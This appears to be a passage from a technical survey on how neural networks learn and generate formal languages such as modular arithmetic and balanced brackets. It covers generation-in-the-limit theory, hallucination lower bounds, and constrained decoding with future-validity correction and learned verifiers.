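The transformer without position encoding scores 76 percent on arithmetic but exactly at chance on cycle navigation, which only requires keeping a running remainder. It probably uses a shortcut in the arithmetic strings. A likely candidate is multiplication by 0, which cycle navigation lacks. If the rules evaluate an expression strictly from left to right, "× 0" resets the value to 0, so nothing before it affects the result.

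The usual order of operations makes this shortcut much weaker, because "× 0" removes only one term of a sum. *RoPE is Dead, Long Live RoPE* (2026) uses that order, so 2 − 3·0 + 4 equals 1 modulo 5. Its four-layer transformers did no better than chance with every position encoding tested, whether or not the expressions had brackets.

**Linear recurrent networks.** A simple recurrent network has to process tokens one after another in training, which is slow on long texts. Linear recurrent networks avoid this with an update that is linear in the state H, as *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) explains:

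H_i = A(x_i) H_{i−1} + B(x_i)

The matrix A determines what the network can track. Its eigenvalues are the factors by which it stretches the state in particular directions. If they all lie between 0 and 1, stored information can only persist or fade. An eigenvalue of −1 flips the state, which is enough to track parity. Counting modulo 5 requires a rotation by 72 degrees, as in the clock.

*Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024) extended the permitted range of eigenvalues from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] in two existing designs, Mamba and DeltaNet. The networks were trained on lengths 3 to 40 and tested on lengths up to 256. Both improved substantially on modular arithmetic with and without brackets, DeltaNet more than Mamba. For each token, DeltaNet's matrix can reflect the state along one direction. *DeltaProduct* (2025) multiplies two or more such matrices per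 token, so it can also rotate the state, since two reflections make a rotation. Its largest gain over DeltaNet was on expressions with brackets.

Modular arithmetic is still harder with brackets. In 2026, *Improved state mixing in higher-order and block diagonal linear recurrent networks* reported that its block-diagonal networks solved the version without brackets but struggled with the one that has them.

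Li and colleagues' results help separate the need for a stack from the need to compute a remainder. They gave transformers and recurrent networks an artificial stack, trained them on inputs of up to 40 symbols and tested them on inputs of 41 to 100 symbols. The transformers in this table write from left to right.

| Network | Reverse a string (%) | Evaluate nested expression (%) | Solve for z (%) |
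|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 55.4 | 30.2 | 20.2 |
| Transformer with stack | 100.0 | 29.5 | 20.3 |
| Recurrent network | 81.0 | 75.8 | 56.7 |
| Recurrent network with stack | 100.0 | 91.0 | 89.9 |

Reversing a string requires a stack but no arithmetic, and both architectures solved it when given a stack. Adding a stack did not improve the transformer's arithmetic. The transformer evidently lacked a way to update a remainder, which the recurrent network had even without a stack. Only the recurrent network with a stack came close to solving the arithmetic tasks.

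### Classifiers that check only the form

Butoi and colleagues trained small networks to accept or reject equations that included the result. The networks trained on 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols, half of them valid, and were tested on strings of up to 500 symbols. On modular arithmetic without brackets, the best recurrent networks and LSTMs scored almost 100 percent and the best transformer scored 88 percent. The transformers typically reached about 98 percent on new strings of up to 40 symbols, so most of their errors came from the greater length. The equations are evaluated strictly from left to right, so "× 0" cancels everything before it, which may have helped all three architectures.

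On cycle navigation, all three architectures peaked at 93 percent accuracy. A valid string, such as `>=>><2`, is a list of moves followed by the final position, where `=` means stay. According to Butoi and colleagues, the networks failed on invalid strings that had the right format but the wrong last digit.

The negative examples mix random strings with lightly edited valid ones, which explains the number. Random strings almost never have the right format, but changing one move in a valid string often leaves the format intact and makes the last digit wrong. Based on a rough calculation from the editing procedure, about 7 percent of all test strings are such near misses. A network that accepted every well-formed string without tracking the position would therefore score about 93 percent.

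Larger networks, more training data and more near misses did not remove this ceiling. Yet in Delétang and colleagues' experiments, recurrent networks and LSTMs solved cycle navigation perfectly. Those networks had to output the final position, so checking the format would not have raised their scores. Butoi and colleagues suggest that the extra task of validating the format may explain the difference.

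One group of transformers also had to predict all the legal next tokens at every step. For cycle navigation this is a large hint, because the only legal digit is the current position. The network chosen from this group reached 98.7 percent accuracy on short strings, compared with the 94.6 percent that most of the others reached. On strings of up to 500 symbols its accuracy fell to 76.7 percent, so it had learned much of the remainder rule, but only for the lengths it trained on.

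### Why the modulus matters

When numbers are written in digits, a network's ability to handle longer numbers can depend on the modulus. For example, 357 + 268 = 625, which is 25 modulo 100 and 19 modulo 101. The last two digits of each number are enough to get the result modulo 100, since 57 + 68 = 125 is also 25 modulo 100, but the result modulo 101 depends on every digit.

A finite automaton could handle either modulus by reading one digit d at a time and replacing its current remainder r with the remainder of 10r + d. For 357 modulo 101, it would hold 3, then 35, then 54. For 268, it would end at 66. The two remainders add up to 120, which reduces to 19. A transformer doesn't necessarily learn this procedure.

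Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks*, analyzed transformers with absolute position encoding, which labels each digit by its fixed place. They argue that such a model, if trained to add modulo p only on numbers of up to n digits, learns to ignore every digit beyond the nth from the right. For n = 4, the model adds only the last four digits of each operand. If A and B are the numbers formed by the ignored digits, the true sum exceeds the model's sum by 10⁴(A + B), so the model's answer is correct only if p divides this difference.

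Let p′ be p divided by its greatest common divisor with 10⁴. The condition then holds exactly when p′ divides A + B. This happens about 1/p′ of the time for sufficiently long operands, and never when A + B is less than p′.

The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of six-layer transformers on sums with different operand lengths. Each model trained on 100,000 sums in which the longer operand had four digits.

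| Modulus | p′ | Predicted for long operands | 4 digits | 5 digits | 7 digits | 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 99.3 | 93.1 | 91.4 |
| 51 | 51 | 1.96 | 99.3 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 101 | 101 | 0.99 | 100 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 150 | 3 | 33.3 | 100 | 33.2 | 32.3 | 33.7 |
| 200 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 99.8 | 93.7 | 93.5 |
| 201 | 201 | 0.50 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

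The predictions are close for the moduli that don't divide 10⁴. With five-digit operands, A + B is at most 18, so a network that ignores the fifth digit can never be right modulo 101. Its score of 0.0 percent is below the 1 percent expected from guessing, which suggests a systematic error. With seven or more digits, the same error would give about 1 percent accuracy, so accuracy alone would not distinguish it from guessing.

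Modulo 150, the network scores about 33 percent on long operands, roughly 50 times the 1/150 baseline. It gets the remainder modulo 50 right, because that depends only on the last two digits. The remainder modulo 3 depends on every digit, and the network gets it right only by chance, so about one answer in three is correct. This network needed longer training than the others, and Xu and colleagues started it on shorter sums.

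The theory is less accurate for the moduli 50 and 200. Both divide 10⁴, so digits beyond the fourth should not affect the answer, yet the networks' accuracy falls to between 91 and 94 percent at nine digits. The theory assumes unlimited training, but in the actual training data the places beyond the fourth digit held only padding zeros, so the networks had no examples that could teach them to ignore other digits there.

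## Can a model learn validity from valid examples alone?

Most of the networks described so far trained only on valid strings. Nothing in their training data marked `([)]` as wrong, yet they were supposed to avoid writing it. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) calls such evidence one-sided, because the learner sees more and more positive examples but is never explicitly corrected. An overly permissive rule is hard to eliminate with such evidence, since it also accepts every training string.

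### A rule with an unknown number

Suppose a string of 1s is valid when its length is a multiple of some whole number m, which the learner doesn't know. The first three examples have lengths 12, 18 and 30. Since m divides all three, it must be 1, 2, 3 or 6. A string of length 24 is valid in all four cases, while one of length 9 is valid only if m is 1 or 3. A cautious learner can therefore always write valid strings without knowing m, by using only lengths that are multiples of 6.

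Being cautious can limit how much of the language the learner covers. If m is 6, it covers the whole language, but if m is 3 it covers only half, and if m is 1 only a sixth. An example of length 15 would rule out 2 and 6 as values of m and make every multiple of 3 safe. But someone trying to mislead the learner could withhold that example for as long as they liked.

### Generation in the limit

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, model this kind of problem as a game between a learner and an opponent. Both know a list of candidate languages, each with infinitely many strings. The opponent secretly picks one of them, K, and reveals its strings one at a time in any order, as long as every string of K appears eventually. After each example, the learner outputs a string and gets no feedback on it. The learner generates in the limit if, from some step on, every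 output belongs to K and is not among the examples so far.

In an older version of the game, which Mark Gold introduced in 1967, the learner must name K instead. This is much harder. Suppose the candidates are Dyck-(2,1), Dyck-(2,2), Dyck-(2,3) and so on, plus Dyck-2. The opponent shows strings of depth 1 until the learner guesses Dyck-(2,1). The learner must do so eventually, or it would fail when that is the right answer. The opponent then adds strings of depth 2 until the learner guesses Dyck-(2,2), and continues in the same way. If the opponent leaves no string out, the examples together make up Dyck-2, but the learner never stops making wrong guesses.

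Generating from the same list is easy because the learner can join examples end to end. Joining them never increases the maximum nesting depth, so the result is valid in every candidate language that contains the examples.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation in the limit is possible for every countable list of languages, including the list of all context-free languages. At step t, their method works as follows:

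1. Take the first t languages on the list and discard any that lack one of the examples.
2. Call a remaining language critical if every remaining language before it on the list contains all of its strings.
3. Output a new string from the last critical language.

This works because the opponent eventually reveals a string missing from each language that comes before K on the list and doesn't contain all of K, and the learner discards those languages. From then on, K is critical, and any critical language further down the list lies inside K. Once the learner has also reached K's position on the list, all its outputs are valid.

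Suppose the candidates are the multiples of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and m is 3. After the lengths 12, 18 and 30, the learner has considered only the first three candidates. The multiples of 3 are not critical, because some of them, such as 9, are not multiples of 2. The learner therefore picks the multiples of 2 and may write a string of length 2, which is invalid. If the examples are still all multiples of 6 at step six, the learner switches to the multiples of 6 and makes no more mistakes. It starts to cover the whole language only after an example such as 15.

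No program can test in general whether one language contains another. The full algorithm therefore compares the languages on a finite set of strings that grows over time.

### Validity versus breadth

This method can keep settling on narrower languages forever, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether every method must give up breadth in this way. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, proved that a learner can eventually produce every unseen string of K, and no invalid ones, only if it could also have named K. The multiples of m meet this condition because the string of length m eventually appears, and from then on the greatest common divisor of the lengths equals m. The list of bracket languages does not meet it.

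Even a learner that is allowed to miss finitely many strings cannot succeed for the regular languages as a whole, and the bracket list shows why. After enough examples of depth at most d, the learner must be ready to produce all but finitely many strings of Dyck-(2,d), and nothing deeper, in case that is the target. If the target is Dyck-2 instead, the learner is then missing infinitely many strings, and this happens at every depth. Kalavasis and colleagues also extended their results to examples drawn at random, so the difficulty doesn't come only from an opponent choosing unhelpful examples.

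*Density Measures for Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) gives a more encouraging answer. It lists the strings of K in a fixed order and measures breadth as the share of the first N that the learner ever outputs, as N grows. The original algorithm's share can fall to zero, but the paper constructs an algorithm whose share always stays positive. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) reports that a later algorithm guarantees a share of one half. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the learner may not repeat examples, and in the worst case the opponent reveals the other half as examples.

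A learner that commits to a whole language at each step may have to alternate between broad and narrow guesses. Strings of depth at most 2 make up 9 percent of the Dyck-2 strings of length 16 but only 0.008 percent of those of length 40, and for any fixed depth the share tends to zero as length grows. Suppose the learner guesses Dyck-2 whenever an example sets a new depth record, and otherwise guesses the language bounded by the current record. If K has a depth limit, the records eventually stop, and every later guess contains only valid strings. If K is Dyck-2, the learner switches forever between all of Dyck-2 and a depth-limited part of it. Kleinberg and Wei proved that some lists force every such learner to alternate in this way.

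### How many examples?

Theorems about the limit don't specify how many examples a learner needs. For a finite list of candidate languages, some fixed number is enough, whichever language the opponent picks. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Language Generation in the Limit*, studied how large that number is. It must exceed the size of every finite overlap between candidates, because if the opponent shows exactly the strings that some candidates share, any new string is invalid in at least one of them.

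For regular languages, the number of examples needed can be enormous. With three automata of ten states each over two symbols, the upper bound is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ examples, and double-exponential growth is provably unavoidable in the worst case. For context-free languages, no program can compute a sufficient number, even for a list of two languages. The proof turns any program into two grammars that share exactly 2ᵗ strings if the program stops after t steps. If we could compute a sufficient number, we could use it to decide whether any program ever stops, which is impossible.

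The usual test languages are much easier than these worst cases. Inserting a 0 into a digit string leaves its sum unchanged, so a learner that only pads its examples with zeros writes valid strings from the first example, whatever the modulus. Similarly, a learner can write balanced bracket strings by joining the examples it has seen. Neither learner has found the rule in any useful sense, so almost all of the difficulty in these languages is in covering the full range of valid strings.

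*On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit with Noise* (Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) calculates how the bound changes in other settings. For automata that never return to a state after leaving it, the bound in the example above drops from 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 2²⁸, or about 268 million. This restriction excludes bracket languages and digit sums, whose automata return to earlier states. If k of the examples are invalid, the bound rises by only k times the number of candidates. Letting the learner check whether each of f strings is valid has the same effect on the bound as removing f candidates, which can reduce it exponentially. For context-free languages, a sufficient number of examples remains uncomputable in every setting.

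### Probabilities as indirect negative evidence

A language model has an advantage over the learner in this game, because the frequencies of its training strings are informative and its probabilities must add up to 1. Any probability it gives to invalid strings leaves less for valid ones. The divergence formula in the section on measurement implies that a model with a validity rate of 1 − ε has an expected loss at least −log(1 − ε) above the minimum, which is roughly ε for small ε. Training on valid strings alone therefore penalizes a model for giving probability to invalid ones.

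The penalty adds up over many examples. Suppose a model has the same relative frequencies among valid strings as a perfect model but puts 0.1 percent of its probability on invalid ones. It gives each training string 0.999 times the probability that the perfect model does, so over 5,000 strings the perfect model assigns the whole training set about 150 times as much probability.

Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024) turned this idea into a theorem in *Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case*. Suppose the true distribution is one of N candidate models, and the learner picks the candidate with the lowest log loss on the training data. To keep the rate of invalid output below ε, the learner needs a number of examples proportional to (log N)/ε, and no strings labeled as invalid. Matching the whole distribution to within ε takes a number proportional to (log N)/ε², which is a thousand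 times more when ε is 0.001. They also proved that a learner restricted to the candidates sometimes needs at least 1/(8ε) examples.

This helps explain why Allen-Zhu and Li's networks, trained only on valid strings, generated mostly valid strings. But the theorem assumes that the true distribution is among the candidates.

### When no candidate model fits

Hanneke and colleagues studied what happens without that assumption. In one of their examples, an n-gram model, which predicts each character from the previous n characters, is trained on mathematical formulas in LaTeX. An n-gram model cannot match braces that are arbitrarily far apart, but it could avoid errors by always closing a brace within n characters and never nesting braces. Another n-gram model that leaves braces unmatched may give the training formulas a higher probability, and training for the lowest loss then favours this model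 even though it writes invalid formulas.

The proposed remedy is a validity oracle, which tells the learner whether any string it submits is valid. The learner must find a model that almost never writes invalid strings and whose coverage loss is at most ε₁ higher than that of the best fully valid model in the class. The number of queries it needs depends on whether the learner is proper, meaning it must return a model from that class.

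A bracket version of one of their examples shows the difference. Suppose every available model writes `()` half the time and one particular long string the other half, with a different long string for each model. The training data contain only `()`, and only one of the long strings is valid. A proper learner has to search for that string by submitting long strings one after another, while a learner that may build its own model can write `()` every time.

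Hanneke and colleagues proved that even for a simple class, uniform distributions over boxes in d dimensions, a proper learner can need a number of queries that grows exponentially with d, however many valid examples it has. In their construction, the training data give no information about which box is correct, and each query rules out at most one of exponentially many candidates.

Their improper algorithm avoids this cost:

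1. Fit the best model that gives no probability to any string known to be invalid.
2. Sample from it and submit the samples to the oracle. If all are valid, return the model.
3. Otherwise add the invalid samples to the list of forbidden strings and go back to step 1.
4. If no model passes after a set number of rounds, pick one of the fitted models at random. Keep an output only if some later model could also have produced it, and otherwise output a known valid string.

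The number of queries grows in proportion to (log N)/(ε₁²ε₂), where N is the number of models in the class and ε₂ is the permitted rate of invalid output.

Rittler and Chaudhuri found a method that needs fewer queries when the validity rule comes from a limited family. The learner fits a model as usual, asks the oracle whether the model's outputs are valid, learns a checker from the answers and discards any output the checker rejects. If low-loss models already produce valid output a reasonable share of the time, this takes about D/ε₂ queries, apart from logarithmic factors, where D is the family's VC dimension, the size of the largest set of strings that its rules can label in every possible way. There are 5,049 digit-sum rules with a modulus from 2 to 100, counting each required remainder separately, so D is at most 12. For an error rate ε₂ of one in a thousand, the learner would need on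 the order of 12,000 queries.

### From classification errors to generation errors

Kalai and colleagues approached the question from the other side, by asking how much invalid output a model must produce if it can't tell valid strings from invalid ones. The section on measurement gave their bound:

1 − V(q) ≥ 2 · (misclassification rate) − |L|/|E| − δ

Let A be the set of strings that the classifier accepts, which are those with a probability above 1/|E|. Since half of the test strings come from p and half from E:

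2 · (misclassification rate) = p(valid strings outside A) + (share of E inside A)

Each invalid string in A has model probability above 1/|E|, so the share of E inside A is at most the model's total probability for those strings. The other term, 1 − p(A), differs by at most δ from 1 − q(A), the model's total probability for rejected strings. The valid rejected strings have probability at most 1/|E| each, so at most |L|/|E| in total, and the remaining probability belongs to invalid strings. The right-hand side is therefore at most the model's rate of invalid output plus |L|/|E| plus δ, which is the bound.

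The bound's usefulness depends on the ratio |L|/|E|. Of the 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) strings of 16 brackets, 366,080 belong to Dyck-2, so the ratio is about 0.00009. For digits from 0 to 4 with a required sum modulo 5, one string in five is valid and the ratio is 0.25. Suppose a well-calibrated model misclassifies 10 percent of the test strings. For brackets, at least about 20 percent of its output must then be invalid. For digit sums, the lower bound is negative and gives no information unless the misclassification rate exceeds 12.5 percent. For parity, the ratio is 1, so the bound is practically useless.

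This doesn't make digit sums easier to generate. Modulo 5, a model that ignores the remainder generates an invalid string 80 percent of the time. Such a model also assigns many invalid strings the same probability as valid ones, so a single probability threshold separates them poorly.

Kalai and colleagues give a better bound for prompts with exactly one correct answer among C options. The error rate is at least 2(1 − 1/C) times the lowest misclassification rate that any model in the family can achieve with a threshold, with no calibration term. If the prompt is a digit string without its last digit, C is 5. Models that can't detect the remainder at all misclassify half of the cases, so the bound is 2 · 0.8 · 0.5, or 80 percent, which equals the error rate of guessing.

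The same bound applies to brackets. A trigram model, which uses only the last two tokens, cannot distinguish `(()` from `[()`. If the two prompts are equally common and the model must choose between `)` and `]`, it is wrong at least half the time.

The calibration term δ is small after ordinary pretraining because it equals the slope of the loss as the probabilities of all accepted strings are rescaled. If that slope weren't close to zero, rescaling would lower the loss, so training would not be finished. Later training for other goals or a lower sampling temperature can make δ large. A model can therefore escape the bound by giving up calibration, as a program that writes only `()` does.

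*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) established a lower bound on errors for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a calibrated model should be expected to get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. *Innovation* (2026) describes the error rate in terms of missing mass, the total probability of true items absent from the training data, and adds new lower bounds. These results don't carry over to brackets. In a sample of long Dyck-2 strings, almost every string appears only once, yet a program with a stack can write new ones without error because they all follow a short rule.

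### Error rates and efficient learning

Generation in the limit permits only finitely many mistakes, but real models keep making them. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore allowed infinitely many mistakes at a limited rate. They proved that every increase in the permitted rate makes it possible to generate new collections of languages, all of them uncountable. The rules that can be written as finite computer programs are countable, and they include the rules for brackets and arithmetic, so in principle generating either never requires a permanent error rate.

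The share of outputs that are invalid can differ from the share of distinct strings that are invalid. Suppose 900 of a model's 1,000 samples are `()` and the other 100 are invalid strings, all different. Then 90 percent of its outputs are valid, but only one of its 101 distinct strings is valid.

Other work from 2026 considers computing time and memory. In *PAC Learning to Sample* (Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis, 2026), the learner receives random valid strings of n bits, all equally likely, and must produce a sampler with nearly the same distribution. With unlimited time, the number of examples it needs scales with the VC dimension. A simple case is a language of 20-bit strings in which the bits at certain hidden positions must have an even sum. Adding two valid strings bit by bit modulo 2 always gives another valid string. About 30 random examples are almost certainly enough to build every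 valid string by such additions, so the learner gets perfect validity and full coverage without negative examples.

Other rules are much harder. Assuming that a certain kind of digital signature is secure, the paper constructs languages where a learner can efficiently find a rule that fits labelled examples, and can efficiently sample from any rule it knows, but cannot learn to sample when given only valid examples. This is plausible because anyone can check a signed message, but only the key holder should be able to write a new one. *On Computational Hardness of Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026) describes languages for which a learner with unlimited computation makes no mistakes, while one limited to a polynomial number of queries makes more mistakes than any given polynomial. For finite automata, *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) reports a sharp memory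 threshold. A learner with exponential memory can identify the language exactly, but one with less can be left with an exponentially large gap between its language and the target.

### Which assumptions do the experiments meet?

| Assumption | Random Dyck strings | Digit sums modulo 5 | Equations modulo 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every training string is valid | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Infinitely many valid strings (generation in the limit) | Yes | Yes | No, only 9,409 for addition |
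| Finitely many possible strings (classification bound) | Only with a length limit | Only with a length limit | Yes |
| Far more invalid than valid strings (classification bound without prompts) | Yes | No | Yes, 96 to 1 if well formed |

The table covers models trained to generate strings. The recognizers in earlier sections were trained on labelled invalid strings as well as valid ones, so their results are not evidence about learning from valid examples alone.

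The theorems assume that the true distribution is among the candidates. Standard networks never quite meet this assumption, because a softmax gives every invalid string some probability, though they can come very close for brackets within a depth limit. The theorems also assume that the learner finds the best candidate, but gradient descent may not. Altabaa and colleagues' networks failed on 8-bit parity even though their training set covered every string, so missing information can't have caused the failure.

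Neither a low divergence nor the guarantees based on random examples give much protection against errors after prefixes that are rare or absent in training. The membership test in the experiments is an exact validity oracle that takes almost no compute, but ordinary training never uses it.

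## Can a checker consulted during generation remove the errors?

A program can instead run the membership test while the model writes. An exact checker for brackets or digit sums removes every wrong token with little computation. The task becomes harder when valid strings must also appear with the right probabilities, or when the checker is a trained network.

### Rejecting strings or tokens

In rejection sampling, the model writes a complete string, the program runs the membership test, and the model starts again if the string fails. This takes 1/V attempts on average, where V is the model's validity rate. A model with a validity rate of 95 percent rarely needs a second attempt, but one with a rate of 0.1 percent needs about a thousand attempts on average.

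Tokenwise rejection catches mistakes sooner than rejection sampling. The program draws one token and uses a process verifier to check whether the string so far is a viable prefix. If it isn't, the program redraws that token. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* compares the two methods on an extreme case, where a model writes D random bits and only the string of all 0s is valid. Writing one string takes D calls to the model and succeeds with probability 1/2ᴰ, so rejection sampling needs D · 2ᴰ calls on average. Tokenwise rejection needs about two draws per position, or 2D calls. For strings of length 10, rejection sampling averages 10,240 calls and tokenwise rejection about 20.

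Tokenwise rejection also takes far fewer calls than rejection sampling for brackets. Suppose a model picks each of 16 symbols at random from the four Dyck-2 brackets. About one string in 11,700 is valid, so rejection sampling, at 16 calls per string, takes about 188,000 calls on average. At least one of the four symbols is always viable at each position, so tokenwise rejection takes at most four calls per position on average, or 64 for the whole string.

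Constrained decoding produces the same probabilities as tokenwise rejection but never has to redraw a token. At each step, the program sets the probability of every non-viable token to zero, rescales the rest to sum to 1, and draws once. For Dyck-k, the stack determines which tokens are legal.

This rules out every bracket error except leaving brackets unclosed. A length limit prevents that error too, because the checker then forbids new opening brackets once closing the open ones would take all the remaining positions.

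### When every prefix is viable

When the digits of an output must have a sum that leaves a required remainder, a process verifier cannot reject anything until the last digit, where it allows only digits that give that remainder. The output is always valid, but the verifier has done the arithmetic. Similarly, to constrain the result of "(1+2)·3 =", the verifier has to evaluate the expression, so a correct answer is no evidence that the model could have evaluated it.

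The repair also works only if the model gives the required digit some probability. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* constructs a parity example where it doesn't. A valid string has D bits and an even number of 1s. The model generates the first D − 1 bits at random, and its last bit always makes the number of 1s odd, except after one secret prefix. The task is to find a valid string that the model can produce, so the string of all 0s, though valid, generally doesn't count.

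Any method that works only by calling the model must search for the secret prefix, because no other prefix reveals anything about it. The number of calls therefore grows in proportion to 2ᴰ⁻¹. For D = 21 there are about a million prefixes to search.

The paper uses this example to show that generation can be intractable without a process verifier. But a process verifier, as the paper defines it, would not help here either. It accepts every shorter prefix, because each one can still become an even string. After the wrong prefix, the model never produces the last bit that the verifier would accept.

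A more informative checker would take the model into account. Let f(s), the future validity of a prefix s, be the probability that the model completes s to a valid string when it generates without a checker. In the parity example, f(s) is positive only along the secret prefix, so a checker that reported it would reveal the right bit at every step. A viability check shows only whether some valid completion exists, however unlikely the model is to write it.

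Even a viability check can require a lot of computation. Suppose each bit in a string determines whether a weight is included, and the string is valid if the included weights add up to a target. Checking a complete string takes one addition per weight, but deciding whether a prefix is viable is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. Brackets and digit sums avoid this difficulty because a stack or a remainder is enough to check a prefix.

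### Valid strings with the wrong probabilities

Constrained decoding changes how often valid strings appear relative to one another. Suppose a model writes three random bits and a string is valid if it contains at least one 0. Rejection sampling gives each of the seven valid strings a probability of 1/7. Constrained decoding does not affect the first two bits, so the model reaches the prefix 11 with probability 1/4 and must then write 0. The string 110 therefore receives all the probability of the forbidden string 111, which raises it to 1/4, while the other six valid strings have 1/8 each.

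Weighting each token by its future validity corrects this. A first bit of 0 makes the string valid whatever follows, so f(0) = 1, while f(1) = 3/4. The first bit should therefore be 1 with probability 3/7 instead of 1/2. After a first bit of 1, f(10) = 1 and f(11) = 1/2, so the second bit should be 1 with probability 1/3. If both bits are 1, the last bit must be 0, so the string 110 has probability 3/7 · 1/3 = 1/7.

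In general, after the prefix s, the program should choose token a with probability

q(a | s) · f(sa) / f(s)

where q is the model's distribution. When these probabilities are multiplied along a valid string x, the values of f cancel, except for the last, which is 1, and the first, which is the validity rate V(q). The result is q(x)/V(q), the same distribution that rejection sampling gives.

Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* that constrained decoding amounts to setting f to 1 for every viable token. They prove that this is exact only when all viable tokens have the same future validity. Digits drawn uniformly at random meet this condition, since every prefix has the same chance of reaching the required remainder. Bracket strings usually don't, because each extra opening bracket needs a closing bracket that the model might not write.

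Park and colleagues had described this distortion in 2024. Their method, grammar-aligned decoding, corrects it by estimating the same future probabilities during ordinary generation. Nie and colleagues extended the analysis to speculative decoding, where a small model drafts several tokens and a large one accepts or replaces them. Speculative decoding speeds up generation but reproduces the distorted distribution. In 33 combinations of model and grammar, the measured output matched that distribution to within 0.007.

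That figure is a total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of strings. It ranges from 0 to 1. For the three-bit example it is 1/4 − 1/7, or about 0.11.

The distortion cannot exceed the model's rate of invalid output. Constrained decoding and rejection sampling both give every valid string x at least probability q(x). These shared probabilities add up to V(q), so the two distributions can differ by at most 1 − V(q). For a model whose output is 99 percent valid, the distortion is at most 0.01.

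Nie and colleagues measured the effect with a toy language model on balanced strings of one bracket type, at most 16 symbols long and three levels deep. Only 988 such strings exist, so they could compute the correct distribution exactly. Strings from constrained decoding had an average length of 5.85 and an average maximum depth of 1.72. The correct averages were 2.77 and 1.09. The table compares several ways of estimating future validity.

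| Estimate of future validity | Distance from correct distribution | Extra model calls per position |
|---|---|---|
| None (constrained decoding) | 0.418 | 0 |
| One token ahead, reusing current probabilities | 0.359 | 0 |
| One token ahead, with new model calls | 0.290 | 1.4 |
| Eight sampled completions per candidate token | 0.018 | 86.4 |
| Exact, from a precomputed table | 0.014 | 0 |

The remaining 0.014 is sampling noise. But an exact table is available only in special cases. For context-free grammars in general, computing future validity is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an NP problem, even if the model's predictions don't depend on context.

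Simple regular languages can show large distortions too. In one test, a model wrote 30 bits, each a 1 with probability 0.7, and a string was valid if it had at most fifteen 1s. Constrained decoding wrote too many 1s early on and then had to finish with 0s. It started with a 1 with probability 0.7, when the correct probability was 0.482, and its output distribution was at a distance of 0.909 from the correct one. A table with 496 entries was enough to correct this, although the language has more than 600 million strings. But such a small table works only because this model's probabilities don't depend on what it has already written. With a real language model, the probability that the output will end up valid depends on the whole prefix.

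The researchers also tested JSON, a common format for structured data, with rules that allowed only 3 to 24 strings. For Qwen3-8B, an open language model, constrained decoding was between 0.174 and 0.681 away from the correct distribution, and the exact correction removed the gap. Looking one token ahead was less reliable, and gave worse results for three of the four formats in tests with a simpler character-level model. For one of these formats, the paper reports two different distances after the exact correction, 0.601 in the main text and 0.006 in the appendix. The smaller number is more plausible, because an exact correction should leave only sampling noise.

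Sampling from the correct distribution isn't always useful. On the short bracket strings, the output of Qwen3-8B with constrained decoding had a distance of more than 0.99 from the correct distribution. But on its own the model wrote a valid string only about once in 70 million attempts, and nearly all of those strings were empty. The exact correction would return the empty string nearly every time, so someone who wanted brackets would be better off with the distorted output of constrained decoding.

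### A learned verifier for brackets

For many tasks nobody can write an exact process verifier, and the alternative is to train one. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* tests a trained verifier on brackets, where an exact checker can grade the results. The language model was the six-layer transformer from the section on measurement, which was trained on 32-symbol strings with few square brackets but had to complete prompts full of them.

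The experimenters collected 441 completions with mistakes and cut each one off at its first error. They added 441 correct strings with the same distribution of lengths. The verifier was a single linear layer that used the model's internal activity at the last symbol to predict whether the string was still correct. They trained it on 792 of the 882 strings, and it classified the other 90 with an average accuracy of 93 percent.

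During generation, the verifier checks the string after every token. When it reports an error, the program does the following:

1. Erase the last B tokens.
2. Rewrite those B positions, each time taking the model's most likely token.
3. Return to ordinary sampling, and stop backtracking after Q corrections.

The first test used prefixes that ended just before one of the model's mistakes. The model completed 33 percent of them correctly without backtracking and 92 percent with up to four corrections of six tokens each.

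Accuracy depends heavily on how far the program backs up. In a related test, the experimenters forced one backtrack at each of these prefixes. Erasing one token raised accuracy only from 33 to 37 percent, while erasing eight raised it to 79 percent. Some of this gain comes from making the task easier. The original prompts had at least 25 of the 32 symbols, so erasing eight always removes part of the prompt that confused the model.

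The next test used 10,000 new prompts, with up to four corrections of four tokens. The table gives the average number of invalid completions over five runs.

| Sampling method | No verifier | With verifier and backtracking |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling, threshold 0.9 | 240 | 179 |
| Ordinary sampling | 462 | 200 |

Greedy rewriting was essential. When the program erased tokens but sampled their replacements in the ordinary way, nucleus sampling produced 246 errors, no better than with no verifier. The experimenters added the greedy step because unusual prefixes seemed to cause the mistakes, and choosing the most likely tokens leads back to more familiar prefixes.

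The paper earlier reports a baseline accuracy of 94.23 percent on this kind of prompt with a nucleus threshold of 0.9, which would mean about 577 errors in 10,000 instead of 240. It does not explain the difference, and chance is an unlikely cause unless the earlier set of prompts was small. The comparison between 240 and 179 does not depend on the accuracy figure.

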